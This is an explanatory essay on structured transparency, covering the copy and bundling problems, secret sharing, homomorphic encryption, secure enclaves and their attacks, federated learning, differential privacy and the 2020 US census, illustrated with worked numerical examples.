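# The Copy Problem and the Bundling Problem in Structured Transparency

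## The two problems and the framework built around them

Structured transparency aims to let people use information for an agreed purpose while preventing any other use. The usual example is showing a driver's licence at a bar. The barman only needs to know whether the customer is old enough to drink, but the card also shows a name, home address, height and eye colour. He could memorise or photograph all of it, and the customer would probably never know.

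The fact came with other facts attached, and the barman now holds a copy. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) called the first difficulty the bundling problem and the second the copy problem. They argued that the two do much to explain why people so often have to choose between using sensitive data and protecting it. Andrew Trask leads OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes free software for working with data while keeping it private, and several of his co-authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford.

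In the paper's definition, a system shows structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, fixed in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with the knowledge. An election is an old example. Officials should count every vote and the public should learn the total, but nobody should learn how anyone else voted, and the secret ballot more or less achieves this. Communities disagree about which rules are right, so the paper covers only how to enforce a set of rules once people have chosen it.

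### Copying

The copy problem is that once someone has shared information, they have no technical control over what the recipient does with it. A contract or privacy law may punish misuse afterwards if someone notices it, but nothing in the file itself stops a dishonest recipient from opening or copying it.

DukeMTMC, a video dataset for training systems that track people from camera to camera, shows how little withdrawing a dataset achieves. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how machine learning researchers make and use datasets, gives the history. The footage came from eight surveillance cameras on the Duke University campus in 2014. The people filmed had not consented, and the data was shared openly with researchers in the United States, Europe and China. The dataset was taken down on 2 June 2019, after reporting in the *Financial Times* and research by Adam Harvey and Jules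 LaPlace. Researchers later found that DukeMTMC and another withdrawn dataset, MS-Celeb-1M, were still widely available on file-sharing sites and inside derivative datasets. According to *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), published papers used the withdrawn data hundreds of times, months after the retractions. *Syft 0.5* (Hall, Cebere and colleagues, 2021), which describes OpenMined's software, concludes from the case that nobody can guarantee a copy no longer exists, even when its holder means well.

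It is partly fair to call Duke's researchers careless for making the footage public, and *Data and its (dis)contents* acknowledges that close supervision by an institutional repository can help. But a restricted release would have ended the same way as soon as one licensed user passed the files on.

The problem also gets worse as more parties take part. In the 2024 revision of the paper by Trask and his co-authors, whose introduction is reproduced in the LessWrong post *Structured Transparency*, each potential collaborator estimates how likely misuse is and how much it would hurt, then weighs that against the benefit of taking part. If *n* parties all need each other's data, each has to trust *n* − 1 others, which makes *n*(*n* − 1) sharing relationships. That is 2 for a pair, 90 for ten hospitals and 9,900 for a hundred. Any party that expects to lose by the arrangement can limit or block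 it. The formula assumes that every party sends data to every other. If they all send it to one central body instead, there are only *n* transfers, but that body then holds everyone's data.

### Bundling

The bundling problem is that people often cannot share one fact, or get anyone to believe it, without revealing others. Trask and colleagues give two causes.

Sometimes the way information is encoded prevents one fact from being separated from the rest. For example, it is very hard to remove the personal information from an MRI scan without damaging what a cancer researcher wants to see. In other cases the fact is easy to separate, but nobody will trust it alone. A customer could cut the date of birth out of a licence and show a barman only that, but the barman also has to compare the card with the person in front of him, as Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploring the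 Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. Even the date of birth is more than he needs, because it makes no difference to him whether the customer is 19 or 49, as OpenMined's beginner lesson *Limitations of Information Flows* points out.

Both causes apply to surveillance footage. A camera over a front door records every passer-by, car and dog in order to capture the rare burglar. A court that wants to know whether a suspect was there also needs the surrounding footage to interpret the relevant moment.

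According to the 2020 paper, the bundling problem arises from the consequences of copying, because the extra details on the licence would do little harm if the barman could not keep or reuse them. In the revision, bundling amplifies the copy problem. Both seem right, but the second is more useful in practice because it implies that a person who cannot control copies can still reduce the damage by sending less. If the barman had learned only "over 18", he would still have a copy, but it would be worth almost nothing to him.

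OpenMined has since described two more varieties of bundling. In artificial bundling, the facts could easily be separated, but someone with power prefers to keep them together. For example, a news site demands an email address before it will show an article, a free trial asks for full personal details and a credit card, and a messaging service makes users agree that it may scan the images and links they send. Better cryptography doesn't help the news site's reader, because the site can already show an article without collecting an address. The remedy has to come from elsewhere, and Trask and colleagues suggest that legislators could require apps to keep personal data on the user's device or to protect whatever leaves it.

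The other variety, use bundling, concerns AI. As OpenMined's position paper *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* defines it, someone who gives data to train a model cannot choose which of the model's later predictions the data will support. The data must support all of them or none, and OpenMined thinks that most owners therefore choose none. The paper attributes the problem to addition. Training a neural network adds up the effects of a huge number of examples in the same set of weights, and those effects can't then be told apart, just as nobody can tell whether a 7 came from 1 + 6 or from 2 + 5.

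OpenMined's proposed answer is attribution-based control. Its *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* requires that data owners decide how much to contribute to each prediction and that AI users decide which sources each prediction should rely on. The model would keep widely shared knowledge, such as grammar, in a common core. Facts that belong to particular sources would stay in separate parts, which the model would consult over a network and which their owners could refuse to supply. As evidence that this could work, the position paper cites RETRO, a language model that looks up text in an outside database and matched GPT-3 with about 25 times fewer parameters. This is encouraging evidence that a good deal of knowledge can be stored outside the weights, but it does not show that thousands of owners could each withdraw their share without spoiling the result. OpenMined says that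 its central assumptions need testing: that networks can separate common from source-specific knowledge, that the source-specific part divides by owner, and that the pieces then combine efficiently.

The amount of unused data is also uncertain. OpenMined estimates that six orders of magnitude more data exists than AI developers now use. A proposal for attribution-based control from IFP, a Washington think tank, sets out the comparison behind such estimates: a few hundred terabytes of training data against the 180 to 200 zettabytes that the world has digitised. That ratio is in the hundreds of millions, well above OpenMined's estimate, but the zettabyte figure includes every kind of file, whether or not a model could learn from it. For text alone, the position paper puts the gap at roughly 3,500-fold, but this is also doubtful because the paper's figures contradict each other. It says people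 produce about 150 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day in total, but over 1,850 trillion a day in email and instant messages alone.

### Why an overseer does not settle it

Appointing someone to watch the recipient creates a new problem, because that person needs to be watched too. OpenMined's lesson gives the example of a student who wants to study medical records. The university asks the student's supervisor to prevent misuse, but while the records sit on the student's laptop, the supervisor is unlikely to find out what happens to them. So the records move to the supervisor's machine, where the supervisor can see everything the student does. Now the supervisor can misuse them, so the university has to watch the supervisor, and someone has to watch the university.

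An overseer who sees everything needed to prevent misuse could misuse it too. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem ("recursive enforcement" in the 2024 revision). Political systems cope with a similar problem by dividing power between bodies that check one another. It is harder to see how several people could share control of a file that must be stored on one computer, though some forms of secure computation, which process data while it stays hidden, now allow roughly that.

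Bluemke and colleagues list a fourth difficulty, the edit problem. Whoever stores information can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell. The recipient therefore worries about whoever had the data before, whereas in the copy problem the sender worries about the recipient.

### Three flows and five components

The framework treats each of these situations as an information flow, the movement of information from those who hold it, through any processing, to those who receive a result. Trask and colleagues sort flows into three kinds, from least to most difficult.

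In a messaging flow, one party sends another a fact that the recipient can trust, and the recipient learns nothing else. Sealed envelopes and encrypted messages already do much of this, but they don't help when someone shows a licence at a bar, which is also a messaging flow. In a service provider flow, an outside party computes something and returns it to the owner of the data, as a doctor or a film recommendation website does. In an aggregation flow, the party in the middle wants to learn something for itself, such as an average over many users or the one suspicious record among millions.

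Computing on information without seeing it is much harder than delivering it unseen. A postman can deliver a letter without reading it, but a doctor cannot diagnose a patient without knowing the symptoms. Before modern cryptography, nearly every service that had to work on information needed someone who could see it.

The paper then divides the task of controlling a flow into five components, and uses a letter to explain them.

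| Component | What it guarantees | In the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Those who process the information cannot see it | The envelope |
| Output privacy | The recipient cannot work back from the result to the inputs | Leaving sensitive details out of the text |
| Input verification | The recipient can check where the inputs came from, or that they have a stated property | The signature |
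| Output verification | The recipient can check that the processor ran the agreed computation | The wax seal |
| Flow governance | Everyone with a stake in the information can rely on the rules, because no one can change them without authority | A safe with a combination that only the recipient knows |

Input privacy hides information from whoever handles it on the way to the recipient, while output privacy limits what the recipient can infer from it. A sealed envelope provides only the first, since it hides a letter from the carrier but doesn't limit what the reader can learn. Verification tends to conflict with both kinds of privacy because a recipient who sees less has less to check. This is why tax auditors have traditionally had to read the accounts.

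The letter works less well for the last two rows. Nobody computes anything on a letter, so the seal and the signature do nearly the same job, and the paper acknowledges that the distinction between the two kinds of verification can disappear in such cases. An auditor who checks that a company's payroll followed the tax code is a clearer example of output verification. The safe that only the recipient can open is a weak example of flow governance because it is only a stronger envelope, whereas flow governance is about who may change the rules. The paper gives a better example elsewhere, a deposit box that needs several keys.

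Not every flow needs all five components. The authors think smart electricity meters need three. Detailed readings could help cut both carbon emissions and household bills, but they also reveal when people are at home and what they are doing, even which television channel they are watching. The meter company needs only certain results from the readings, such as a statistic or a trained model. Input privacy would let it run its service without seeing the full readings, while the customer kept the only copy. Output privacy would stop it from reconstructing a household's habits from the results. Flow governance would give part of the control to outsiders who are unlikely to side with the company against its customers, such as a consumer group or an environmental organisation.

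Trask and colleagues leave out both kinds of verification here, arguing that nobody in the flow has an incentive to falsify the data or the computation. That seems fine for a service that studies demand across a city. It would fail if the same readings determined the bill, because a customer could save money by under-reporting. They bring verification back in their credit-scoring example, where the personal data carries signatures that any tampering would invalidate.

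According to an appendix to the 2020 paper, software cannot prevent every leak once somebody has to act in the physical world, because the action itself reveals information. A cloud service could in principle translate an encrypted document without ever reading it, but a taxi driver cannot collect a passenger from an encrypted address. An intermediate case is an app that keeps people with COVID-19 out of a nursing home. Everyone in the queue would see who had to leave, and early in the pandemic people had physically attacked suspected carriers. The suggested fix is to make the app wrong on purpose, so that nine refusals in ten are false alarms, and to have each person it refuses go back to their car and run it again in private. Bystanders then learn little from a refusal. The drawback is that for every ten infected visitors, ninety healthy ones also have to go back to their cars. The paper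 says that the example illustrates a principle and is not an endorsement of such apps.

### Origins and versions

The idea that privacy depends more on appropriate information flow than on secrecy comes from Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech. Under her theory of contextual integrity, people care most about whether the flow of their information follows the norms of the setting where they shared it. OpenMined's *Lessons from Our Privacy Opportunity* gives the example of a patient who shares medical data with a doctor to get a diagnosis but does not expect it to reach an insurer or an employer. Hall and colleagues describe structured transparency as an extension of this theory. Nissenbaum offers a way to judge which flows are appropriate, and the five components specify what a system must guarantee to produce such a flow.

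Ben Garfinkel, who co-wrote the paper, had already made a similar case about surveillance in a 2018 talk in San Francisco. A police officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb can either open it and see everything inside or leave it shut and learn nothing. With a bomb-sniffing dog, the officer opens the bag only if the dog barks. If the dog were never wrong, the officer would learn only whether there was a bomb. Garfinkel pointed out that the bag's owner benefits too, because they can see that a dog did the search and hear whether it barked, so the officer would find it hard to lie about the result. All this depends on the dog's accuracy, since each false alarm leads the officer to open an innocent person's bag.

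The name came from Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, and the 2020 paper thanks him for it. His later essay, *Security without Dystopia* (July 2024), includes some devices much simpler than cryptography, such as a cap on the number of queries an investigator may make, a time window after which records close, and permissions that overseers can revoke. He also counts Cold War arms control as a case, because the United States and the Soviet Union let each other look into their missile silos by satellite. Each could confirm that the other was keeping to what it had agreed, without exposing other secrets.

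The paper exists in two versions. The December 2020 version has five authors and covers three problems: copying, bundling and recursive oversight. The March 2024 revision adds the edit problem and treats copying as the central problem, which the other three make worse. It also adds four authors, Teddy Collins, Iason Gabriel, William Isaac and Drexler, all of whom Trask and colleagues had thanked in the first version's acknowledgements. The 2020 abstract counts copying among barriers that are "less fundamental than they often appear", while the 2024 abstract says that the copy problem is not solvable and claims progress only on the others. This is mainly a change of emphasis, because the body of the 2020 text already said that the copy problem "can never truly be solved (and arguably should not be)".

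### The case for leaving the copy problem unsolved

The words in that parenthesis are surprising, and the paper does not defend them beyond citing a video by Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner. OpenMined argues for them in its lesson. Computers work by making copies, so anyone who wants to prevent the copying of a particular file has to put software on other people's machines that supervises what they do and overrules them. The entertainment industry has done this with digital rights management, the locks on films, songs and e-books. OpenMined agrees that artists deserve payment and that a narrow limit on copying their work would be ideal, but it holds that no such limit is possible and that the software needed is very invasive. The freedom to copy lets anyone who holds a person's data copy it, but it also lets that person copy whatever data they hold.

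Doctorow opened *The Coming War on General Computation* by telling his audience that the talk was about general purpose computers, which he considered a more important subject than copyright. In *Dead canary in the coalmine*, he calls a computer's ability to run any program that anyone can think of "an iron law of nature". If so, a computer that refuses to copy a film is an ordinary computer running an extra program that works against its owner, rather than a simpler kind of computer. Such locks have spread to other products. According to the abstract of another of his talks, among the University of Waterloo Computer Science Club's *Tech Talks*, makers of cars and even insulin pumps now insist on authorised parts and software, with the side effect that reporting a potentially fatal bug can be a felony.

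The people filmed by Duke's cameras might reasonably reply that the freedom to copy has done nothing for them. But a lock strong enough to protect them would have to be on every computer that might hold the footage, and someone other than the computer's owner would have to control it. A company could use the same lock to stop an employee from keeping evidence of fraud. This objection to locks is much weaker when the computer's owner accepts the lock willingly, as a hospital might if it couldn't otherwise receive another hospital's records. Most of the methods Trask and colleagues recommend are meant to avoid the issue by not handing over a readable copy.

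## Computing on data without handing over a copy

Suppose three hospitals want to know how many cases of a rare disease they have treated in total, but none will tell the others its count. Secure multi-party computation is a family of methods that let several parties compute a joint result while each keeps its input private. The simplest, additive secret sharing, needs only addition and random numbers.

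### Splitting a number into shares

Hospital A has 12 cases, B has 7 and C has 20. They do all their sums modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, so 139 becomes 39. Hospital A picks two random numbers from 0 to 99, here 55 and 80, and then finds the third number that makes the sum equal its count. That number is 77, because 55 + 80 + 77 = 212, which is 12 modulo 100. A keeps the 55 and sends the 80 to B and the 77 to C. The other two hospitals split their counts in the same way.

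| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count | 55 | 80 | 77 | 12 |
| B's count | 31 | 44 | 32 | 7 |
| C's count | 68 | 9 | 43 | 20 |
| Announced sum | 54 | 33 | 52 | 39 |

Each hospital adds up the three shares in its column and announces only the sum. The announced sums, 54, 33 and 52, add up to 139, which is 39 modulo 100, the right total.

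B learns nothing about A's count from the one share it has seen, the 80, because A was equally likely to send an 80 whatever its count was. Once the hospitals announce their sums, B can subtract its own 7 from 39 and learn that A and C have 32 cases between them, but not how many each has. A faster computer wouldn't help B, since there is no code to break. The hospitals have to choose a modulus larger than any total they could reach, because 139 cases would also have come out as 39.

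But if B and C combine their counts, they can subtract 7 and 20 from 39 and get A's 12. No cryptography can prevent this, because they don't need the shares, only their own counts and the total that the hospitals agreed to publish. The method provides input privacy, but output privacy requires other tools, such as adding noise to the result. More participants help somewhat, since with ten hospitals, nine would have to combine their counts to work out the tenth's exactly.

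The method also depends on everyone being honest. If A announced 64 instead of 54, the total would come out as 49 and nobody could tell. Stronger protocols, which take somewhat more work to run, can detect a false sum but not a mistake a hospital made earlier when counting its cases.

Multiplication is harder than addition. The product (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃)(*b*₁ + *b*₂ + *b*₃) has nine terms, and each hospital can compute only one of them from its own shares. The other six mix shares from different hospitals, so the hospitals have to exchange disguised messages for every multiplication. This is why Trask and colleagues describe multi-party computation as needing little computation but a lot of messaging. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* that the messages become the main overhead for a language model, and that such systems also depend on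 the parties not colluding.

Searches can work in a similar way. In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel described police who know that one person robbed three banks but don't know who. Traditionally, they would collect records from the cell towers near all three banks, covering tens of thousands of people, and look for a number that called from each place. A protocol published in 2014 gives them only the names that appear in all three sets of records, perhaps one or two. Garfinkel also mentioned a 2015 protocol that finds tax fraud by comparing companies' reported purchases and sales without collecting their accounts. He believed that Estonia's government had used it.

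Secret sharing also allows several people to control one file, which seemed hard when the file had to sit readable on one computer. If a university, a hospital and a patients' group each hold one share of a set of records, nobody can compute on the records unless all three take part, and any of them can refuse. An overseer can therefore block misuse without being able to read the data. The arrangement fails if all three pool their shares, so the choice of holders matters a lot.

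### Encrypted arithmetic

With homomorphic encryption, one server does all the computation. The client encrypts its data and keeps the key, and the server adds and multiplies the encrypted numbers without decrypting them. It returns an encrypted result that only the client can decrypt. Neural networks consist mostly of additions and multiplications, so a server can run one this way. Some steps need other functions, such as the exponentials and division in softmax (which turns scores into probabilities), and programmers approximate these with polynomials. Each multiplication also uses up some of the encrypted data's limited capacity for further multiplications, and when little is left, the server has to restore it with a slow procedure called bootstrapping.

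The time needed to compute on encrypted data has fallen quickly. Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta with openly available weights, has become a common test. *Cerium* (2025), a system that spreads the work over several graphics processors, took 43 seconds to process an encrypted prompt with it. On a single NVIDIA H100, Fan and colleagues needed 366.4 seconds for a prompt of 128 tokens, against 1,651.9 seconds for an earlier method on the same chip. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) cut this to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

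These times cover only reading the prompt. The model writes its answer one token at a time, but the usual encryption scheme, CKKS, is efficient only when it processes thousands of numbers at once. In *ROSETTA*, Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that a softmax over 1,024 numbers took 44.1 seconds under CKKS. Moving the division to a second encryption scheme, TFHE, cut this to 22.2 seconds.

Without encryption, an H100 reads a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B in a small fraction of a second, so the encrypted version is still thousands of times slower. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026), Bicakci called homomorphic encryption impractical for models of this type by several orders of magnitude. That still seems right for a chatbot, but it is too pessimistic for smaller jobs, because You and colleagues ran BERT-Base, an older and much smaller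 language model, under encryption in 15 seconds on one H100. A hospital with a few hundred encrypted notes to classify overnight could accept that speed.

The client also has to trust the server to run the right program. Fan and colleagues assume that the server may try to learn the data but follows the protocol. If it instead ran a model that needs less computation, the client would get a worse answer without being warned.

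The security of CKKS depends on the difficulty of a mathematical problem called ring learning with errors (Ring-LWE). In learning with errors, an attacker sees many equations in the same secret numbers, each off by a small random amount, and has to find those numbers. The ring version gives the equations a regular algebraic structure, which makes the arithmetic faster but might also give an attacker something to exploit.

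In November 2026 Anthropic published an attack that does exploit it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, reviewed the work in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack needs a large quantum computer and applies to certain structured problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE. For a fixed number of structured blocks, its running time grows roughly as *n*^O(log *n*), where *n* is the degree of the ring (the size of each block), so security increases much more slowly with *n* than cryptographers had believed. The attack is nowhere near practical against the American standards for quantum-resistant encryption and signatures, since breaking even their smallest versions this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers.

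The panel estimated the resources the attack needs only for those standards, which use rings of degree 256. Homomorphic encryption uses much larger rings, with a degree of 65,536 in the bootstrapping benchmark from You and colleagues. Since the attack's advantage grows with the degree, cryptographers have good reason to work out the resources needed at that size. But the assessment doesn't show that anyone can now break encrypted computation, even with a quantum computer. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) likewise describes the attack as needing extremely large degrees and having no practical form yet.

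TFHE relies mainly on the unstructured version of the problem, although its bootstrapping also uses rings. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that they are secure. The panel also expects the attack on structured lattices to improve in the near future.

### Enclaves

Secure enclaves avoid nearly all of this slowdown. The program works on ordinary readable data inside a protected part of the processor that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) puts the slowdown on an H100 at less than 5 per cent. The three hospitals could send their counts to an enclave that adds them up, reports the total and deletes everything.

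The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private signing key from these numbers, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate authenticating the matching public key. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a new key to encrypt everything the enclave puts in RAM. It destroys this key when the enclave stops. An administrator who reads the memory from outside the enclave sees only encrypted data.

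The hospitals also need to know that the program inside really does just add. This is the job of attestation. As the enclave starts up, each layer of software takes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the next layer before handing over control, and the chip signs a report containing all the fingerprints. A hospital then goes through these steps:

1. It sends a random number that the report has to include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
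2. It checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.
3. It compares the fingerprints with those of software it is willing to trust.
4. It encrypts its count with a public key from the report, so that only this enclave can read it.

A fingerprint is of little use unless someone knows which program it belongs to. To establish that, the hospital or somebody it trusts has to rebuild the program from its published source code and get an identical file. Even then, as Bicakci points out, attestation can show which software ran but not that it made a good decision. Software with a security hole will also pass. If the approved system leaves remote login open, for example, an administrator can log in and change the code after the chip has signed the report.

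The user also has to trust the chip's manufacturer to guard its certification keys and to write sound firmware, since the lowest layers are closed source and outsiders cannot rebuild them. Trask, Messing and colleagues accept this, but argue that a cloud provider could not get at the data without colluding with the manufacturer, even by physically inspecting the RAM.

That argument looks much weaker after TEE.fail, an attack that researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published in October 2025. They built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. The processors they attacked always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, which leaves patterns that the researchers used to recover signing keys from Intel machines. Anyone with such a key can forge a report that software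 is running in an enclave when it isn't. Two attacks published a few weeks earlier, Battering RAM and WireTap, had targeted servers with an older type of memory.

Intel and AMD replied that they don't design their enclaves to resist someone with physical access to the machine. This is consistent with their documentation, but it does little to reassure a customer whose main worry is the cloud provider, which has physical access to every machine it rents out. A forger can also use a key taken from any genuine chip, even one outside the customer's machine, until the manufacturer revokes it. The user therefore has to know where the enclave is and who guards the building.

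StackWarp, an attack that researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany described in January 2026, needs no soldering or special equipment. It used a processor flaw to let a malicious host interfere with programs inside AMD's enclaves, and AMD issued a fix. Users can guard against such flaws more easily, because the attestation report includes the firmware version and they can refuse to send data to a machine that hasn't installed the update.

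### Training where the data is

Federated learning sends the model to the data. In federated averaging, the standard method, a server sends the current model to a set of clients, which might be hospitals or phones. Each client trains it for a while on its own records and returns the changed weights. The server then averages them, giving more influence to clients with more records:

*w* = Σ (*n*ₖ / *n*) *w*ₖ

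Here *w*ₖ is the weight that client *k* returns, *n*ₖ is the number of records it has, and *n* is the total number of records. Suppose one client has 100 records and returns a weight of 2.0, while another has 300 and returns 4.0. The new weight is 0.25 × 2.0 + 0.75 × 4.0 = 3.5. A real model has millions or billions of weights, and the server repeats the process for many rounds.

The records stay where they are, but the updates can reveal them. For example, a linear layer computes *y* = *Wx* + *b* from an input *x*. Training it on one example changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the error. If *g* is the gradient with respect to the output *y*, then the gradient for the bias *b* is also *g*, and the gradient for the weights *W* is *g* times the input. Anyone who sees both gradients can recover the input by dividing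 the weight gradient by the bias gradient.

If the input is (3, 5) and *g* for one output is 0.2, the client's weight gradient for that output is (0.6, 1.0) and its bias gradient is 0.2. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (3, 5), the patient's exact record. If the client instead sends its new weights after one training step, the server can subtract the old weights and do the same division, because the step size cancels out.

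Averaging gradients over several examples can hide the individual records. If a second patient has the record (1, 9) and a *g* of 0.6, the summed gradients become (1.2, 6.4) and 0.8, and the division gives (1.5, 8), which is neither patient's record. But if only one patient in the batch affects a particular output, the division still recovers that patient's record exactly, and a dishonest server can choose the model's weights to make this happen.

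*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well three approaches to reconstruction work in practice. The first starts from a guess and adjusts it until it would produce the same update that the client sent. The paper considers this the most practical attack, although its results were unsatisfactory. The second uses an image generator to fill in what the update doesn't reveal, but it depends on too many favourable conditions. The third calculates the record directly, as in the example above, but clients can easily detect it when the server has to tamper with the model first.

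This is fairly reassuring for a hospital that trains on large batches and checks the models it receives. It is still much weaker than a guarantee, because it covers only the attacks people have tried so far, and averaging does little to protect a client with only a few records.

Secure aggregation removes most of the opportunity by showing the server only the sum of the updates. Every pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients have the updates 5, 8 and 2, again modulo 100. The first and second agree on 30, the first and third on 71, and the second and third on 46. The first sends 5 + 30 + 71, which is 6 modulo 100. The second sends 8 − 30 + 46 = 24, and the third sends 2 − 71 − 46, which is 85. Each number looks random to the server, but they add up to 15, the correct sum, because each random number is added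 once and subtracted once. For a weighted average, each client multiplies its update by its record count before applying the random numbers.

Phones often lose their connection, and one missing client would leave its random numbers uncancelled and ruin the sum. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017), Bonawitz and colleagues at Google addressed this by having clients split the secrets behind their random numbers into shares and give them to one another in advance. If a client drops out, the others can reconstruct its secrets as long as enough of them remain.

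Secure aggregation has the same weakness as the hospitals' total. A server that controls all but one of the clients can subtract their updates from the sum to recover the remaining client's update. Secure aggregation also makes sabotage harder to catch, since the server can't inspect individual updates for attempts to corrupt the model.

### The finished model

Training produces a model, which is a file that people can copy. In federated averaging, every participating client receives the current model in each round, so any of them can keep it and use it for something the others never agreed to. Training inside an enclave or under encryption prevents this only until somebody receives the weights.

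The model may also have memorised some of the records. Bicakci cites work by Nicholas Carlini and others showing that outsiders can extract training data from models in use, so even a company that never releases the weights may leak records through the model's answers. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this, because whatever the model memorised was part of the sum that the server was meant to receive.

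## Revealing only the fact that is needed

Two plain counts can leak a patient's record, just as a trained model can. Suppose a group of hospitals uses secret sharing to answer researchers' questions, so nobody sees a patient's record. A researcher asks how many patients have a rare disease and gets 39. She then asks how many patients with the disease were born on any day except 3 March 1961 and gets 38. If she knows her neighbour is the only patient born on that day, she learns that he has the disease.

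This is a differencing attack. The hospitals computed both answers correctly and kept every input hidden, and neither number looks sensitive. Refusing to publish small counts wouldn't prevent it, because 38 and 39 are both too large to be withheld.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, makes the answers slightly random. An algorithm *M* is differentially private if, for any two databases *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and for any set *S* of possible results,

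Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

Here *D* could be the database with the neighbour's record and *D′* the one without it. Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] is the chance that the published answer falls in *S*, which might be "40 or more". Epsilon (ε) limits how much his record can change that chance. The chance can change by a factor of at most 1.11 when ε = 0.1 and at most 2.72 when ε = 1, so a smaller ε means more privacy. Delta (δ) allows for cases where this limit fails. It has to be tiny, because an algorithm that picks one of *n* people at random and publishes their entire record satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/*n*.

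The usual method for a count is the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random number from a distribution that peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, with a scale of 1/ε. If the true count is *c*, the chance of publishing a value near *y* is proportional to e^(−ε|*y* − *c*|). Changing *c* from 39 to 38 changes the distance |*y* − *c*| by at most 1, so the chance changes by at most a factor of e^ε, as the definition requires.

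The standard deviation of this noise is √2/ε. At ε = 1 that is about 1.4, and the published answer will fall between 36 and 42 about 95 per cent of the time. At ε = 0.1 it is about 14, and the 95 per cent range widens to 9 to 69. That much noise makes a count of 39 useless, though it would hardly matter for a count of 39,000. The researcher's trick no longer works at either setting, because even at ε = 1 the difference between her two answers has a standard deviation of 2, and the fact she wants changes that difference by only 1.

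She could ask again and average the answers, so the hospitals also need to limit the total privacy loss. As the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) explains, the ε values of separate queries add up to an overall privacy-loss budget. Ten queries at ε = 0.1 use a budget of 1. If she asks the same question all ten times, the average has a standard deviation of about 4.5, whereas using the whole budget on one query would reduce it to 1.4. The hospitals have to stop answering once the budget is used up, and there is no agreed rule for how large the budget should be.

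### What the guarantee covers

Differential privacy can put "strict upper bounds" on the likelihood that someone could reverse-engineer a data point, as Trask and colleagues write and Bluemke and colleagues repeat, but only with some qualifications. The definition limits a ratio, so the final probability depends on what the attacker believed beforehand. After a result with ε = 1 and δ = 0, someone who thought it 50 per cent likely that the neighbour was ill could reach at most 73 per cent, and someone who was already 95 per cent sure could reach 98. Differential privacy also protects one record at a time, so a family whose four records all reveal the same inherited condition gets a limit of 4ε.

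The bigger gap is that differential privacy does not prevent harm from facts about the population. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can raise the premium of anyone it knows to smoke. The smoker is worse off whether or not his record was in the study, since the study would have reached the same conclusion without him.

Trask and colleagues also suggest that an organisation can use differential privacy to learn about a population without observing individuals' data in detail. This requires an additional measure, such as secure computation or noise that each person adds before sending anything, because in the ordinary arrangement whoever adds the noise sees all the data first.

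### The 2020 census

The United States Census Bureau collects everyone's answers, and federal law forbids it to reveal them. To protect them in the 2010 census, it mainly used swapping, which exchanges some households' records with those of similar households elsewhere. It then published more than 150 billion statistics, many for single blocks, which may have only one resident.

Exact tables can be combined like simultaneous equations to recover individual records. If one table shows that a block has a single man and that he is 62, and another shows that the block's only man is Asian, together they give his record: male, 62, Asian. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, did this for the whole country using 34 of the 180 published sets of tables. In 70 per cent of blocks, home to 97 million people, they could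 verify from published data alone that they had rebuilt every record exactly, with ages grouped into 38 bands.

These records came from the swapped file, so the Bureau's researchers also checked them against people's real answers. A guess that someone belongs to the most common racial group on their block is often right, even without that person's census form. The more informative test was therefore on people outside that group. For 3.4 million such people, each the only one on their block of their sex and age, an attacker could infer race and ethnicity with 95 per cent accuracy.

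Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, had objected to an earlier version of this work, which reported 179 million reidentified people. He argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each would attach different identities to the records. This objection is serious where several reconstructions fit, but it doesn't apply to the blocks where Abowd and colleagues could show that their reconstruction was exact. A failure that affects 97 million people is still very large.

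The Bureau's replacement for 2020 was an algorithm called TopDown. *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2023) describes its two stages. TopDown first adds random noise to counts at every level from the nation to the block. It then adjusts the noisy counts so that none is negative, the counts for smaller areas add up to those for the larger areas containing them, and each state's total population is exactly right.

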